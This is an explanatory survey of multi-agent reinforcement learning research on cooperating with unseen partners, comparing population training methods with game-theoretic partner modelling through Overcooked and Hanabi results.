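# Modelling a partner explicitly or training with many partners: the game-theoretic argument about cooperating with unseen agents

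## The problem of cooperating with an unseen partner

In artificial intelligence and game theory, cooperating with an unseen partner means pursuing a shared goal with a human or artificial agent one has never met. An artificial agent is a program that observes a situation and chooses actions. It is usually prepared for this problem by population training, in which it learns to do well with a varied set of simulated partners. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) still describes population training as a dominant method. Mahlau, Schubert and Rosenhahn (2024), in *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games*, argued instead that "explicit opponent modelling based on game theory can produce better cooperation capabilities", and offered a system called Albatross as evidence.

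An opponent model is an explicit representation of how another agent chooses its actions. The word "opponent" comes from competitive games, but researchers still use it when both players want the same thing. "Partner" is a plainer word for the other agent in a cooperative game.

### Games, policies and best responses

A game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a rule that gives every player a payoff for each combination of actions. In a fully cooperative game, all players receive the same payoff, which machine-learning researchers call a shared reward. The players therefore have nothing to bargain over, and their only difficulty is acting well together.

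A policy assigns a probability to each action a player can take. In a game with many steps, those probabilities can depend on everything the player has seen and done so far. J(π₁, π₂) is the total reward that two players can expect when the first follows policy π₁ and the second follows π₂. A best response to π₂ is a policy π₁ that maximizes J while π₂ stays fixed. If each player's policy is a best response to the other's, the pair is a Nash equilibrium, and neither player can gain by changing alone. Both might still gain by changing together, so an equilibrium can be poor even when the players' interests agree completely.

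### Two small games

In the kitchen game, the agent either relies on its partner to serve the food (Rely) or does the whole job by itself (Alone). The partner either serves (Serve) or does nothing useful (Idle). They choose at the same time and share this payoff:

| | Partner plays Serve | Partner plays Idle |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays Rely** | 1 | 0 |
| **Agent plays Alone** | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Suppose the partner serves with probability p. Relying then earns p on average and working alone earns 0.6, so the agent's best response is Rely when p is above 0.6 and Alone when it is below. Rely with Serve is a Nash equilibrium worth 1. Alone with Idle is also an equilibrium, worth 0.6, because an agent that expects its partner to idle should work alone, and the partner gains nothing by helping an agent that works alone. Both can see that the first equilibrium is better, but the agent doesn't know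 how reliable its partner is.

The two-plan game has a different unknown, which is the plan the partner will pick. Each player picks plan A or plan B, and both receive 1 if the plans match and 0 if they don't. This is the smallest case of a coordination game that *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) uses with any number of actions. Two perfectly competent players can still fail, because matching on either plan is an equilibrium worth 1 and the payoffs give no reason to prefer one over the other. Game theorists call the general difficulty the equilibrium selection problem. A settled choice of one equilibrium is a convention, like driving on the left.

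Language models can fail in the same way as the players in the two-plan game. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models on small mazes. Each of two agents saw a copy of the maze with about half the cells hidden, and the pair had to agree on every move in conversation. Almost all the models did worse when paired with an independent copy of themselves than when working alone with both partial maps. In one failed exchange, an agent gave positions as row then column and its partner read them as column then row, though either order would have worked if both had used it.

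### Why an agent trained with itself fails with strangers

In self-play, an agent trains by playing with copies of itself. The learning algorithm controls both players and searches for the pair of policies with the highest J(π₁, π₂). Self-play has produced superhuman players of chess, Go and poker, and in two-player games of pure conflict its results carry over to new opponents. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Hanabi Challenge* that the equilibria of such games are interchangeable, so each player can take its policy from a different equilibrium and lose nothing. An agent that finds any equilibrium is therefore guaranteed at least its equilibrium payoff against every opponent.

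Mistakes also have different effects in competitive and cooperative games. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small examples. In the competitive one, the agent expects its opponent to play well and settles for a payoff of 3, but gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative one, the agent expects its partner to play sensibly and aims for a payoff of 8, but the partner makes a mistake and both get 1, the lowest possible payoff.

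The same thing happens in the kitchen game. Self-play will normally find Rely and Serve, since that pair earns 1. If the resulting agent is then paired with a partner who serves three times in ten, it earns 0.3 on average, half of what it could earn by working alone. In the two-plan game, the partner's skill doesn't help. If one training run settles on A and another on B, each agent scores a perfect 1 with a copy of itself, but the two score 0 together.

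Agents can also fail with unseen partners because their training did not include the situations those partners create, which is easy to mistake for a clash of conventions. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) isolates this cause with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights one of twice as many bulbs. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal. Whether the bulb's number is odd or even always reveals the animal, whichever button Alice presses, so Bob needs no agreement with her. Yet when Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs by self-play, the Bobs failed with other pairs' Alices, because each had learned only about the bulbs his own Alice lit. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with all of them, only because he had seen more bulbs.

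Researchers measure all of this with cross-play, which means testing agents from separate training runs with each other. For two runs that produced the pairs (π₁, π₂) and (ρ₁, ρ₂), the cross-play score averages the two ways of mixing them:

½ [ J(π₁, ρ₂) + J(ρ₁, π₂) ]

The gap is the average self-play score minus the average cross-play score. In the two-plan game, when half of all runs settle on each plan, the average self-play score is 1 and the average cross-play score is 0.5, so the gap is 0.5.

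The separate runs usually differ only in their random seed, the number that sets the program's random choices, whereas agents built by independent engineers would differ in far more. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether varying only the seed gives misleading results. They varied the code-level details of one algorithm, kept the 11 of 22 versions that played competently, and paired agents within and across versions. The scores were 4.89 within versions and 4.85 across them. This result covers one algorithm in one game, but it is some reassurance that a seed-based cross-play score measures more than a quirk of one team's code. The study did not test partners trained by a different method.

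### Zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork

Two research communities define the problem differently, and the difference affects what counts as a good answer.

Ad hoc teamwork is the older and broader formulation. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010), in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, called for an agent that could "efficiently and robustly collaborate with previously unknown teammates". Their example is strangers in a foreign park who rush to help an injured cyclist without knowing who has a phone, who has first-aid training, or who speaks which language. To compare two candidate agents, they proposed drawing a competent team from a pool of possible teammates, replacing a random member with each candidate in turn, and recording the scores over many such draws. The test evaluates a single agent, and always relative to a pool. The teammates may have been built by anyone, for any purpose,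 and need not know that they are on a team. Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, summarize the setting in three assumptions: no prior coordination, no control over the teammates, and a common objective.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) introduced zero-shot coordination in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. They imagined several firms whose driverless cars will meet in traffic. The firms can't agree on strategies in advance, but they could agree on a learning algorithm for each to run on its own, and the problem is which algorithm to choose. Strictly speaking, then, zero-shot coordination means cooperating with partners trained separately by the same algorithm. In its pure form, the agent also has no time to revise its policy after meeting its partner, whereas in work on ad hoc teamwork, the agent typically learns about its teammates as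 they play.

A game with ten levers shows how much the two answers can differ. Two strangers each pull a lever. If they pull the same one they earn its value, and otherwise nothing. Nine levers are worth 1 and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, which varies from run to run. Hu and colleagues' algorithm, other-play, trains an agent with a partner whose labels for equivalent options have been shuffled, so "always pull the third lever" stops working as a convention. Only the tenth lever can still be identified after the shuffling, so two other-play agents that have never met both pull it and earn 0.9. But Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, note that an ad hoc agent facing a pool of self-play partners should pick among the nine at random, earning about 0.11 on average, because those partners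 never pull the tenth. The same strategy would earn nothing with an other-play partner.

The two-plan game has no odd lever, so if neither player can use the labels A and B, the best expected payoff any algorithm can guarantee in a single round is 0.5, by choosing at random. Players can do better when the game is repeated. Treutlein and colleagues describe an approach that Boutilier proposed in 1999, in which the players choose at random among equally good actions until they match, and then repeat those actions. In the two-plan game, matching takes two rounds on average, and each agent has to observe what its partner did.

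Researchers often use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. Mirsky and colleagues treat zero-shot coordination as a special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all agents have identical rewards. Mahlau and colleagues use "zero-shot interaction" for any encounter with unseen agents. In their cooperative test, Albatross plays with a program trained to copy recorded human actions (behaviour cloning). Albatross's own algorithm did not produce this partner, so under the strict definitions this is a test of ad hoc teamwork. A cross-play score between two copies of a method would neither confirm nor refute the test's result.

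### Overcooked and Hanabi

Most of the evidence comes from two games. One is a research version of Overcooked, which Carroll and colleagues built from the video game of the same name. Two cooks move around a small grid, both acting at every time step. Each has six actions: moving in four directions, waiting, and "interact", whose effect depends on what the cook is facing. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup, tip it into a dish and carry it to the serving point. Every delivery gives both players 20 points, and Carroll and colleagues score episodes of 400 steps. Both cooks can see the entire kitchen, so each mainly has to guess what the other will do next.

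The original benchmark has five layouts. Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents by ordinary self-play in each and obtained these average scores:

| Layout | What it demands | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Avoiding collisions in a tight space | 259 | 257 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Dividing the work to suit each cook's position | 278 | 278 |
| Coordination Ring | Moving around a loop without blocking the partner | 214 | 96 |
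| Forced Coordination | Passing items, since neither cook can finish a soup alone | 199 | 138 |
| Counter Circuit | Handing onions across a counter rather than carrying them round | 163 | 59 |

In the first two layouts, playing with an unfamiliar partner barely lowers the score. In Counter Circuit, an unfamiliar pair delivers about three soups, while a familiar pair delivers eight. An average over all five layouts therefore includes some that barely test cooperation. The cross-play averages also hide wide variation between pairs. In Counter Circuit, the standard deviation, 57, is almost as large as the mean because some pairs work well together and others fail entirely.

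Since testing with people is slow and expensive, Carroll and colleagues also introduced a human proxy, a program that stands in for them. They recorded about 16 games between humans per layout, divided the recordings in two, and trained a separate model to imitate the players in each half. Agents could train with one model, while the other served as the unseen partner.

Hanabi is a card game for two to five players in which communication is the whole difficulty. Each player holds four or five cards facing outwards, so that everyone can see them except their owner. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, with three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5 in every colour. The team tries to build one stack per colour, from 1 up to 5. On each turn a player does one of three things:

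- gives a hint, which points out all the cards of one colour or one rank in another player's hand and uses up one of eight information tokens;
- discards a card, which recovers a token;
- plays a card, which costs the team one of its three lives if the card doesn't fit.

Completing a stack also returns a token. The score is the number of cards on the stacks, at most 25. It falls to zero if the team loses all three lives, though in many studies the team keeps its points.

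Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game. That is too few to tell players the colour and rank of all 25 cards they need to play, so good teams give hints extra meanings. Separately trained agents learn different meanings. Hu and colleagues found a case where an agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner from another training run took it to mean "play your second card". Agents from that self-play method averaged 23.97 points when paired with themselves and 2.52 in cross-play, where they were paired with agents from other runs. A version of the method that added other-play and an extra training task averaged 22.07 in cross-play.

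Hu and colleagues then tested agents with 20 members of a board game club, who averaged 15.75 with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a strong self-play agent under the lenient scoring rule. That self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their seed, so its cross-play score was a poor guide to how it would do with people. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) reports a best self-play score of 24.61 out of 25 but still describes play with unfamiliar partners, especially humans, as unsolved.

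Cross-play failure has turned out to be easier to fix than it looked in 2020. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) kept a standard algorithm and ordinary self-play but raised the entropy bonus, a reward during training for keeping choices random. Cross-play between seeds in Hanabi became nearly perfect, better than the specialised algorithms had achieved. Sustained randomness stops a run from settling early on an arbitrary convention, so private conventions are a result of self-play's usual settings rather than of self-play itself. However, Forkel and colleagues also report that in another benchmark game, Yokai, a bonus large enough to make all runs converge on one policy produced a very poor one.

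The two-plan game shows that no remedy of this kind can give players the information they need to choose the same plan. A policy that treats A and B alike has to toss a coin, so it scores 0.5 both with itself and with strangers. This closes the gap, but the players still fail half the time. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) make the same observation about two players who must pick the same card out of five. Without arbitrary conventions, the players still don't know which card to take, so they need information from something they can observe during the game. The paper's method uses what the partner is looking at.

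### Where the partners come from, and whether the agent identifies them

The choice between population training and partner modelling involves two questions: where the training partners come from, and whether the agent, once in play, works out which kind of partner it has. Stone and colleagues separated these in 2010, when they compared a good ad hoc teammate to someone with a toolbox, each tool suited to a class of teammates, and a method for telling which class is present. Mirsky and colleagues make a similar division. Researchers usually call such a class a type, a hidden property such as skill or preference that determines behaviour. They can write the types by hand, learn them from data or generate them by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Most systems then identify the current teammate by Bayesian updating, which raises the probability of the types that would have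 made the observed actions likely.

Suppose that in the kitchen game half of all partners are steady and serve 90% of the time, while the other half are careless and serve 30% of the time. A random partner then serves with probability 0.6, and an agent that never distinguishes between partners earns 0.6 on average whether it relies on its partner or works alone. Suppose instead that the agent works alone for one round and watches. If the partner serves, the probability that it is steady rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The chance that it serves next time is then also 0.75, so the agent should rely on it. If the partner idles, the chance that it serves next time drops to 0.375, and the agent should keep working alone. The agent's expected payoff in the second round is 0.69, compared with 0.75 if it knew the partner's type for certain.

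This kind of inference can identify only the types the agent has been given. If the same agent trains only with steady partners, it will always rely on its partner, since no observation could indicate that another kind exists. With a careless partner it then earns 0.3. A wider set of training partners would have raised this payoff, but better inference would not. Conversely, an agent that trains with both types but makes no use of what its partner does is stuck at 0.6, however many more partners its designers add in the same proportions.

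Albatross differs from most population-trained agents in two ways. Its training partners come from a game-theoretic model of imperfect play rather than from a collection of separately trained agents, and during a game it estimates how close to rational its actual partner is. If it outscores a population-trained rival, the final score alone does not show whether the training partners, the estimate made during play, or the combination is responsible.

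## The case for training against a varied population

Supporters of population training hold that an agent can cooperate with strangers without any theory of how strangers choose. If it has practised with enough kinds of partner, a new partner will probably resemble one of them, and a response that worked in training will work again. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) argues that the whole difficulty is producing a diverse set of training partners. *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2021) compares varying the partner to a practice in robotics, where engineers randomly vary features of a simulated world so that a robot trained in it can cope with the real one.

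### The objective and the two stages

Let P be the distribution of partners the agent will actually meet. Its designers want the policy π that maximizes

E[ J(π, ρ) ], with the partner ρ drawn from P.

Nobody knows P, so designers replace it with a population of K simulated partners, ρ₁ to ρ_K, and maximize the average score:

(1/K) [ J(π, ρ₁) + … + J(π, ρ_K) ]

The population is built first and then frozen, so that the partners stop learning. The agent then trains by reinforcement learning, with a new partner drawn from the population for each game. Strouse and colleagues stress the freezing because it forces the agent to adapt to its partners instead of waiting for them to adapt to it. The agent learns a best response to the population as a whole.

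This procedure needs no assumption about how partners reason, but choosing the mix of partners in the population means making a guess about P. In the kitchen game, relying on the partner and working alone were equally good for an agent that never distinguished steady partners from careless ones, but only because there were equal numbers of each. With three steady partners to every two careless ones, relying on the partner is better, at 0.66 against 0.6 for working alone.

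Zhao and colleagues worked out what coverage guarantees. They call a human ε-close to a simulated partner if, in every situation, the human's probability of each action differs from the partner's by less than a fraction ε. If C is the agent's score with the worst partner in its population, and a game lasts T steps, the agent's score with that human is above

C(1 − ε)^T

The bound includes a power of T because a small difference at each step can compound over the game. In a 400-step game of Overcooked, the bound guarantees about 67% of C when ε is 0.1%, but less than 2% when ε is 1%. Real people will surely differ from any simulated cook by more than that. The bound shows that the idea is coherent, but the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

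### Fictitious Co-Play and its human study

The best-known method is Strouse and colleagues' Fictitious Co-Play. They trained 32 agents by ordinary self-play, each from a different random seed, so that the pool would contain different conventions, such as which way to step when two cooks meet head-on. They saved three copies, or checkpoints, of each agent: the untrained network, the agent at half its final reward, and the finished agent. The early copies serve as less skilled partners and require no extra training. The final agent then trained with all 96 checkpoints.

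With a human proxy as partner, the agent averaged 10.6 deliveries per game when the checkpoints were included in training, but only 4.7 when it had trained with finished agents alone. With an untrained partner, it averaged 8.6 and 1.0. Adding partners with different network designs brought no further gain. So a large part of the benefit came from practice with partners of varying skill, which Albatross also accounts for by estimating how rational its partner is. The result therefore supports training for weak partners, but it isn't evidence that a population works better than a model of imperfect play.

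Strouse and colleagues then tested the method with 114 people recruited online in the United States. Each person played 20 one-minute games, four in each of five kitchen layouts, with a different agent for each of the four games in a layout. Participants earned ten cents per dish served, and after every second game they said which of their last two partners they preferred. The three main comparison agents were a self-play agent, one from a group of 32 agents trained together, and one trained with a behaviour-cloned human partner.

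People delivered more soups with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with any of its three rivals (p < 0.001 in each comparison), and on each layout it did at least about as well as the others. Participants also preferred it to all three, although the preference over the agent trained on human data was only just significant (p = 0.047). In recorded games from kitchens with two cooking pots, people and the Fictitious Co-Play agent used both pots about equally, while every rival strongly favoured one. This may be one reason for the higher scores.

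The comparison with the group of 32 is the most informative for the argument. Both agents had many training partners, but agents that learn together tend to converge on the same way of playing, and having many partners helped little unless they played differently. The win over the agent trained on human data is weaker evidence, because that agent's model of people came from half of a small set of recordings, five games per layout. None of the rival agents had an explicit game-theoretic model of its partner.

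### Making the partners differ on purpose

Fictitious Co-Play relies on random seeds to make its partners varied. Several methods from 2021 to 2023 instead reward variety directly, and newer work mostly uses these methods as baselines.

In *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Lupu, Cui and colleagues (2021) added a term to the training objective that grows as the partners' trajectories, the full records of their games, become easier to tell apart. The term generalizes the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much several probability distributions differ. In Hanabi, agents trained by other-play averaged 23.65 in cross-play. A best response to an ordinary pool of these agents averaged 23.66, so the pool alone brought essentially no improvement. A best response to a pool trained with the diversity term averaged 24.09. These scores are with partners from the same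 method, and the improvement is small because scores were already near the maximum.

Zhao and colleagues' method, Maximum Entropy Population training, rewards the partners for being unpredictable as a group. In each situation it averages their action probabilities into one mean policy and adds a bonus for the entropy (randomness) of that mean. Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *POPGEN*, write this entropy as the sum of the partners' average individual randomness and the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them, so very different populations can earn the same bonus. In the two-plan game, a partner who always picks A and a partner who always picks B have the same mean policy as two partners who toss coins. Only the ordinary game reward favours the first, more useful pair, because a partner with a fixed plan always matches a copy of itself.

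The method also changes how often the agent trains with each partner. An agent trained to maximize its average score can neglect difficult partners and make up the loss with easy ones. Zhao and colleagues rank partners by how badly the agent is doing with them and draw the difficult ones more often. With their settings and a pool of 15, the most difficult partner comes up about 23% of the time, compared with 7% under equal sampling. Taken to its limit, this approach maximizes the agent's score with its worst partner, which can lower its average score. In the kitchen game, an agent that can't tell partners apart would always work alone, even if most partners were steady and relying on them would earn more on average.

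Zhao and colleagues tested the resulting agent with people recruited online. It beat Fictitious Co-Play and Trajectory Diversity on average across five layouts, and scored about as well as pairs of humans. It also beat two older methods, but the scores for those methods came from an earlier study by Carroll and colleagues.

Both of these bonuses reward partners for acting differently, whereas CoMeDi, the method of *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), rewards them for being incompatible. It adds partners one at a time, training each to score well with a copy of itself and badly with the existing partner it works best with. In the two-plan game, if the existing partner plays A, the new one learns B. But a new partner could also learn to recognize an unfamiliar teammate and fail deliberately. To discourage this, CoMeDi includes games that begin with the new partner and an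 existing one, then switch at a random moment to two copies of the new partner, which must earn as much as possible from that point on. If the new partner wrecked the kitchen before the switch, the two copies score poorly after it.

*PECAN* (2023) combines several policies into a single partner, which yields more varied partners from the same pool. It also gives the agent an encoder that classifies the current partner by skill level. In the paper's human study, the agent outscored all its baselines and received better ratings. The paper leaves identifying a person's pattern of behaviour, and not only their skill level, to future work.

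### Partners with different preferences

All the partners described so far, including the clumsy ones, learned from the game's official score. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, built an Overcooked kitchen that shows why this is a problem. The kitchen accepts soups of three onions or three tomatoes, but the tomatoes are far away, so onion soup is the better choice, and every partner in the Fictitious Co-Play pool learned to cook only onions. When a person who likes tomatoes started a tomato soup, the agent trained with that pool added onions and made the soup worthless. Training more partners from new random seeds would not have helped, because they would have had the same reason to prefer onions.

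Hidden-Utility Self-Play gives each simulated partner a private reward, which is a randomly weighted sum of game events such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup. The partner learns to maximize this reward while playing with an agent that pursues the official score. The researchers then discard partners whose event counts are too similar, and fill half of the final pool of 36 with partners from Maximum Entropy training.

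Yu and colleagues prove that any fixed human policy is equilibrium play under some private reward. The result is weaker than it may seem, because a private reward of zero for everything makes every policy equally good for the partner. In practice, coverage depends on the list of events, which someone who knows the game has to write.

The experiments are more persuasive. Yu and colleagues tested their agent with scripted partners absent from its training pool. When paired with a partner that only put tomatoes in the pot, the agent scored 278, while Fictitious Co-Play, Maximum Entropy training and Trajectory Diversity scored between 16 and 23. With human proxies, it performed about as well as the best of those methods in two of the three older, onion-only layouts, so its advantage largely disappears when the layout gives partners no chance to show their preferences.

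Sixty volunteers, divided among five layouts, then played with the agents. They preferred the Hidden-Utility agent when they were free to play as they liked. It also outscored the others in two of the more demanding kitchens when the volunteers were told to score as highly as possible, reaching 383 in one of them while the others reached at most 324. In the tomato kitchen, it was the only agent that ever correctly added a tomato to a partly filled pot. This flexibility barely reduced its score with people who preferred onions, where it scored 340 and the best rival 344.

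### How many partners are enough

If coverage matters, training with more partners should help, and Strouse and colleagues found that it does, up to a point. When paired with a human proxy, Fictitious Co-Play averaged 8.4 deliveries after training with copies of 4 self-play agents, 10.2 with 16 and 10.6 with 32. Training with 128 raised the average only to 10.8, a difference within the variation between runs. They warned that more complex games might need an unrealistically large population.

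In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games*, Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the computing resources needed to train with many partners. They call their method, ScaPT, "population-size-free". It replaces separate partner networks with one shared network that ends in several small modules. Each module acts as a different partner, so adding a partner requires only another module. A diversity term penalizes a module for valuing the actions that other modules choose. Without this term, the modules soon acted identically and the agent did worse with new partners, even though its training scores looked good.

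Hui and colleagues tested three methods in five-player Hanabi, using the shared network for all of them. The unfamiliar partners were 40 agents from four kinds of self-play. These are the average scores, out of 25:

| Partners in training | Trajectory Diversity | Maximum Entropy | ScaPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.71 | 7.08 | 6.18 |
| 5 | 8.38 | 8.84 | 11.35 |
| 8 | 9.86 | 10.48 | 11.39 |
| 15 | 9.01 | 8.25 | 9.10 |

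All three methods improved when the population grew from two partners to five, then got worse when it grew to 15. With only four training runs per cell and a spread of up to 1.8 points, many of the smaller differences could be noise. The decline at 15 is clearer in ordinary cross-play, where Maximum Entropy training fell from 10.98 to 6.78. Hui and colleagues suggest that each algorithm has its own best population size, but they don't explain why. Yu and colleagues saw a similar decline in Overcooked. When they kept near-duplicates, their pool grew from 36 to 54 and scores dropped markedly in two of three layouts.

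ScaPT's largest reported advantage comes from a test with limited memory, in which it scored 11.39 and the two conventional methods scored 4.22 and 6.69. But the conventional methods could fit only one partner each in memory, so the test mainly shows that training with a single partner works poorly. When every method has eight partners, ScaPT leads Maximum Entropy training by less than a point.

The same study also provides good evidence for population training in general. In two-player Hanabi with the same kinds of unfamiliar partner, a self-play agent scored 7.68 on average and an other-play agent 13.48, while the three population methods, with five partners each, averaged between 14.13 and 15.95. The population methods' scores varied more from one pairing to the next, so the evidence that they beat self-play is much stronger than the evidence that they beat other-play.

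### Partners written as code

Teiletche and colleagues' PopGen, from October 2026, doesn't use reinforcement learning to produce partners. A diversity measure based on trajectories can count two cooks as different because they take different paths through a kitchen, even if they do the same job. PopGen starts instead from descriptions in words. Given an account of the game, a language model proposes many ways of playing it, such as a cook who specializes in putting onions in the pot. It then selects the best candidates and writes each one as a Python program that can play the game. Another model checks recordings of the program to judge whether it behaves as described. If it doesn't, a third step turns the judgement into advice for a rewrite.

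On average, the programs behaved as described in only 66% of the recorded games. Partners trained to maximize reward functions based on the same descriptions did so in only 43%, and agents trained with those partners did worse than agents trained with the programs in all four games tested.

Teiletche and colleagues trained agents with four PopGen partners each and compared them with agents trained by earlier population methods. For the test they wrote four new partners by hand for each game and kept them from the language models. PopGen had the highest average in all four games, and the highest score with 14 of the 16 test partners. In Overcooked the average rewards were:

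| Test partner | PopGen | Self-play pool | Fictitious Co-Play | Maximum Entropy | CoMeDi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only loads the pot | 36 | 12 | 12 | 17 | 11 |
| Loads the pot and starts it | 341 | 242 | 150 | 113 | 81 |
| Only fetches dishes and serves | 53 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 141 |
| Waits at the pot, then serves | 53 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 112 |

CoMeDi did much better with the two partners who serve, because its agent mostly loaded pots. Averaged over all four partners, PopGen scored 121 and CoMeDi 86, but their error bars overlapped. PopGen clearly led in two of the other games, a foraging task and a hunting task.

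Fictitious Co-Play's zeros arose because its self-play partners spent most of their effort on onions, so the agent never needed to fetch any. When it met a partner who only served, neither of them filled the pot. Training with different seeds does not always produce variety. In a simpler game, where two players must meet at one of four equally good landmarks, batches of four self-play agents with different seeds favoured only 2.8 landmarks on average, and in one batch all four agents chose the same one.

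However, these Overcooked baselines look weak. For all 20 self-play agents that Teiletche and colleagues examined, serving rounded to 0% of recorded actions. Partners who almost never deliver a soup have not learned the task, whereas Strouse and colleagues trained their partners until they had learned it. The Fictitious Co-Play pool was also smaller, with four runs instead of 32. PopGen was tested only with scripted partners, not people, and the scripts divide the work by role, which is also how its training partners differ. The results are good evidence that role matters in a kitchen like this one, but weaker evidence of how PopGen would rank against a full-sized population built with an older method, or when playing with humans.

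The number of distinct behaviours had a sharp effect. Teiletche and colleagues filled an Overcooked pool of eight partners with copies of one to eight different programs. With one or two programs, every agent failed completely with at least one test partner. With three or more, the worst-case score rose, and the average score stopped improving after four. Four programs are far fewer than Strouse and colleagues' 32 runs, which suggests that only a few differences between partners in this kitchen require a different response.

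### Variety and coverage

Critics of population training object that a population can vary endlessly and still include no one like the next partner. In the tomato kitchen, for example, no number of onion cooks prepares an agent for a tomato cook. The recent *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* also supports this objection. Its agents learned from games with diverse trained partners, including some from Fictitious Co-Play and CoMeDi, but often scored below random baselines when paired with hand-written partners. However, these agents learned to predict actions from recorded games and were not trained as best responses to the population, so the way they learned may explain the low scores.

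The variety of a training population is better measured by what each partner requires of the agent than by how the partners behave. In the kitchen game, partners who serve 65%, 75%, 85% and 95% of the time behave differently, but the agent's best response to all of them is to rely on the partner. Partners who serve 55% and 65% of the time are hard to tell apart, yet the agent should work alone with the first and rely on the second. Two well-chosen partners are enough to cover this game, while even a thousand might miss one of the two responses if they are chosen badly.

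Two methods used for the benchmark's pool of partners apply this idea. BRDiv selects partners whose best responses differ as much as possible. LBRDiv is designed to find a minimum coverage set, the smallest set of policies that contains a best response to every possible partner. In the kitchen game, this set has two members, Rely and Alone. An agent that has learned every policy in the set can respond well to any partner, including one unlike those it trained with, provided it can work out which policy that partner requires.

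This reply is strong when the set is small, but conventions can make the set very large. If a game contains ten situations, each with its own choice between plan A and plan B, there are 1,024 combinations, and each needs its own matching response. An agent might learn to treat the ten choices separately and need far fewer partners, but the objective doesn't guarantee this.

Another answer is to make the training population resemble the people the agent will meet. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) trains a generative model of partners on simulated agents, adjusts it with a small amount of human data, and samples new training partners from it. This gives a better estimate of P, but it requires human data, and avoiding that was much of the original appeal.

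Supporters can also point out that partner modelling has its own coverage problem. A model that describes partners only by how close their play is to optimal can represent experts, beginners and everyone in between, but not a cook who prefers tomato soup and makes it reliably and skilfully. The agent would have to mistake that preference for a lack of skill.

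## The case for modelling the partner with game theory

A scale from random to optimal play leaves out a great deal about a partner, including which soup it prefers. Mahlau and colleagues accept that loss because an agent can fit such a small description to a stranger quickly, while the game is still going on. Their argument has five premises:

1. When players move at the same time, an agent's best move depends on a move it has not yet seen.
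2. Strangers do not play perfectly.
3. The more a mistake costs, the less often a player makes it.
4. One number, the temperature τ, can therefore summarize how a partner plays.
5. An agent can estimate one number from what its partner does within a single episode.

If all five hold, the agent can learn a separate response for each value of τ during training, then work out which one suits its partner. It therefore doesn't need a single policy that does tolerably well with everybody.

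On the first premise, Mahlau and colleagues contrast simultaneous games with sequential ones, in which an agent sees the other player's move before answering it. The contrast is slightly overstated, since a chess player also has to anticipate replies. The need to predict the partner comes from cooperation at least as much as from simultaneous moves, because an agent with a careless partner in the kitchen game can't safely assume good replies the way a chess player can.

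Few people would dispute the second premise, and the fifth describes something other methods also attempt. PECAN sorts partners into skill levels, but *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) points out that it does so from previous episodes with the same partner. The same paper describes two other methods, TSF and MESH, that adapt within one episode by checking how well each strategy in a library explains the partner's recent actions. So quick adaptation doesn't require game theory. Game theory adds the middle of the argument, which uses a claim about mistakes that lose a lot of reward to place all partners on a single scale.

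### From noisy choice to the logit equilibrium

The third premise began in psychology. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) traces it to work by Thurstone in 1927 and Luce in 1959 on experiments in which people judged which of two lights or sounds was more intense. People usually chose correctly when the difference was large but were less reliable when it was small. Luce's simplest rule makes the probability of choosing each option proportional to its intensity. If payoffs replace intensities, people choose an option worth 3 over an option worth 1 three times out of four.

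That rule breaks down when payoffs are negative. It also changes its predictions when every payoff rises by the same amount: with 10 added to both options, the better one wins only 54% of the time, although nothing about the decision has changed. The logit rule avoids both problems by using exponentials. If u(a) is the expected utility of action a, given what the other players do, the probability of choosing it is

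P(a) = exp(τ u(a)) / Σ_b exp(τ u(b))

where the sum runs over all available actions. Mahlau and colleagues call this policy a smooth best response. At τ = 0 every action is equally likely, and as τ grows the policy approaches an ordinary best response. With two actions, the odds of choosing the better one are exp(τ × the difference in utility). A player with τ = 5 avoids a mistake that costs 0.1 only 62% of the time, but avoids one that costs 0.8 about 98% of the time.

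Economists usually call this number precision and write it as λ. Here a high temperature always means good play, but in much of machine learning it means random play, because the formula divides by the temperature instead of multiplying by it.

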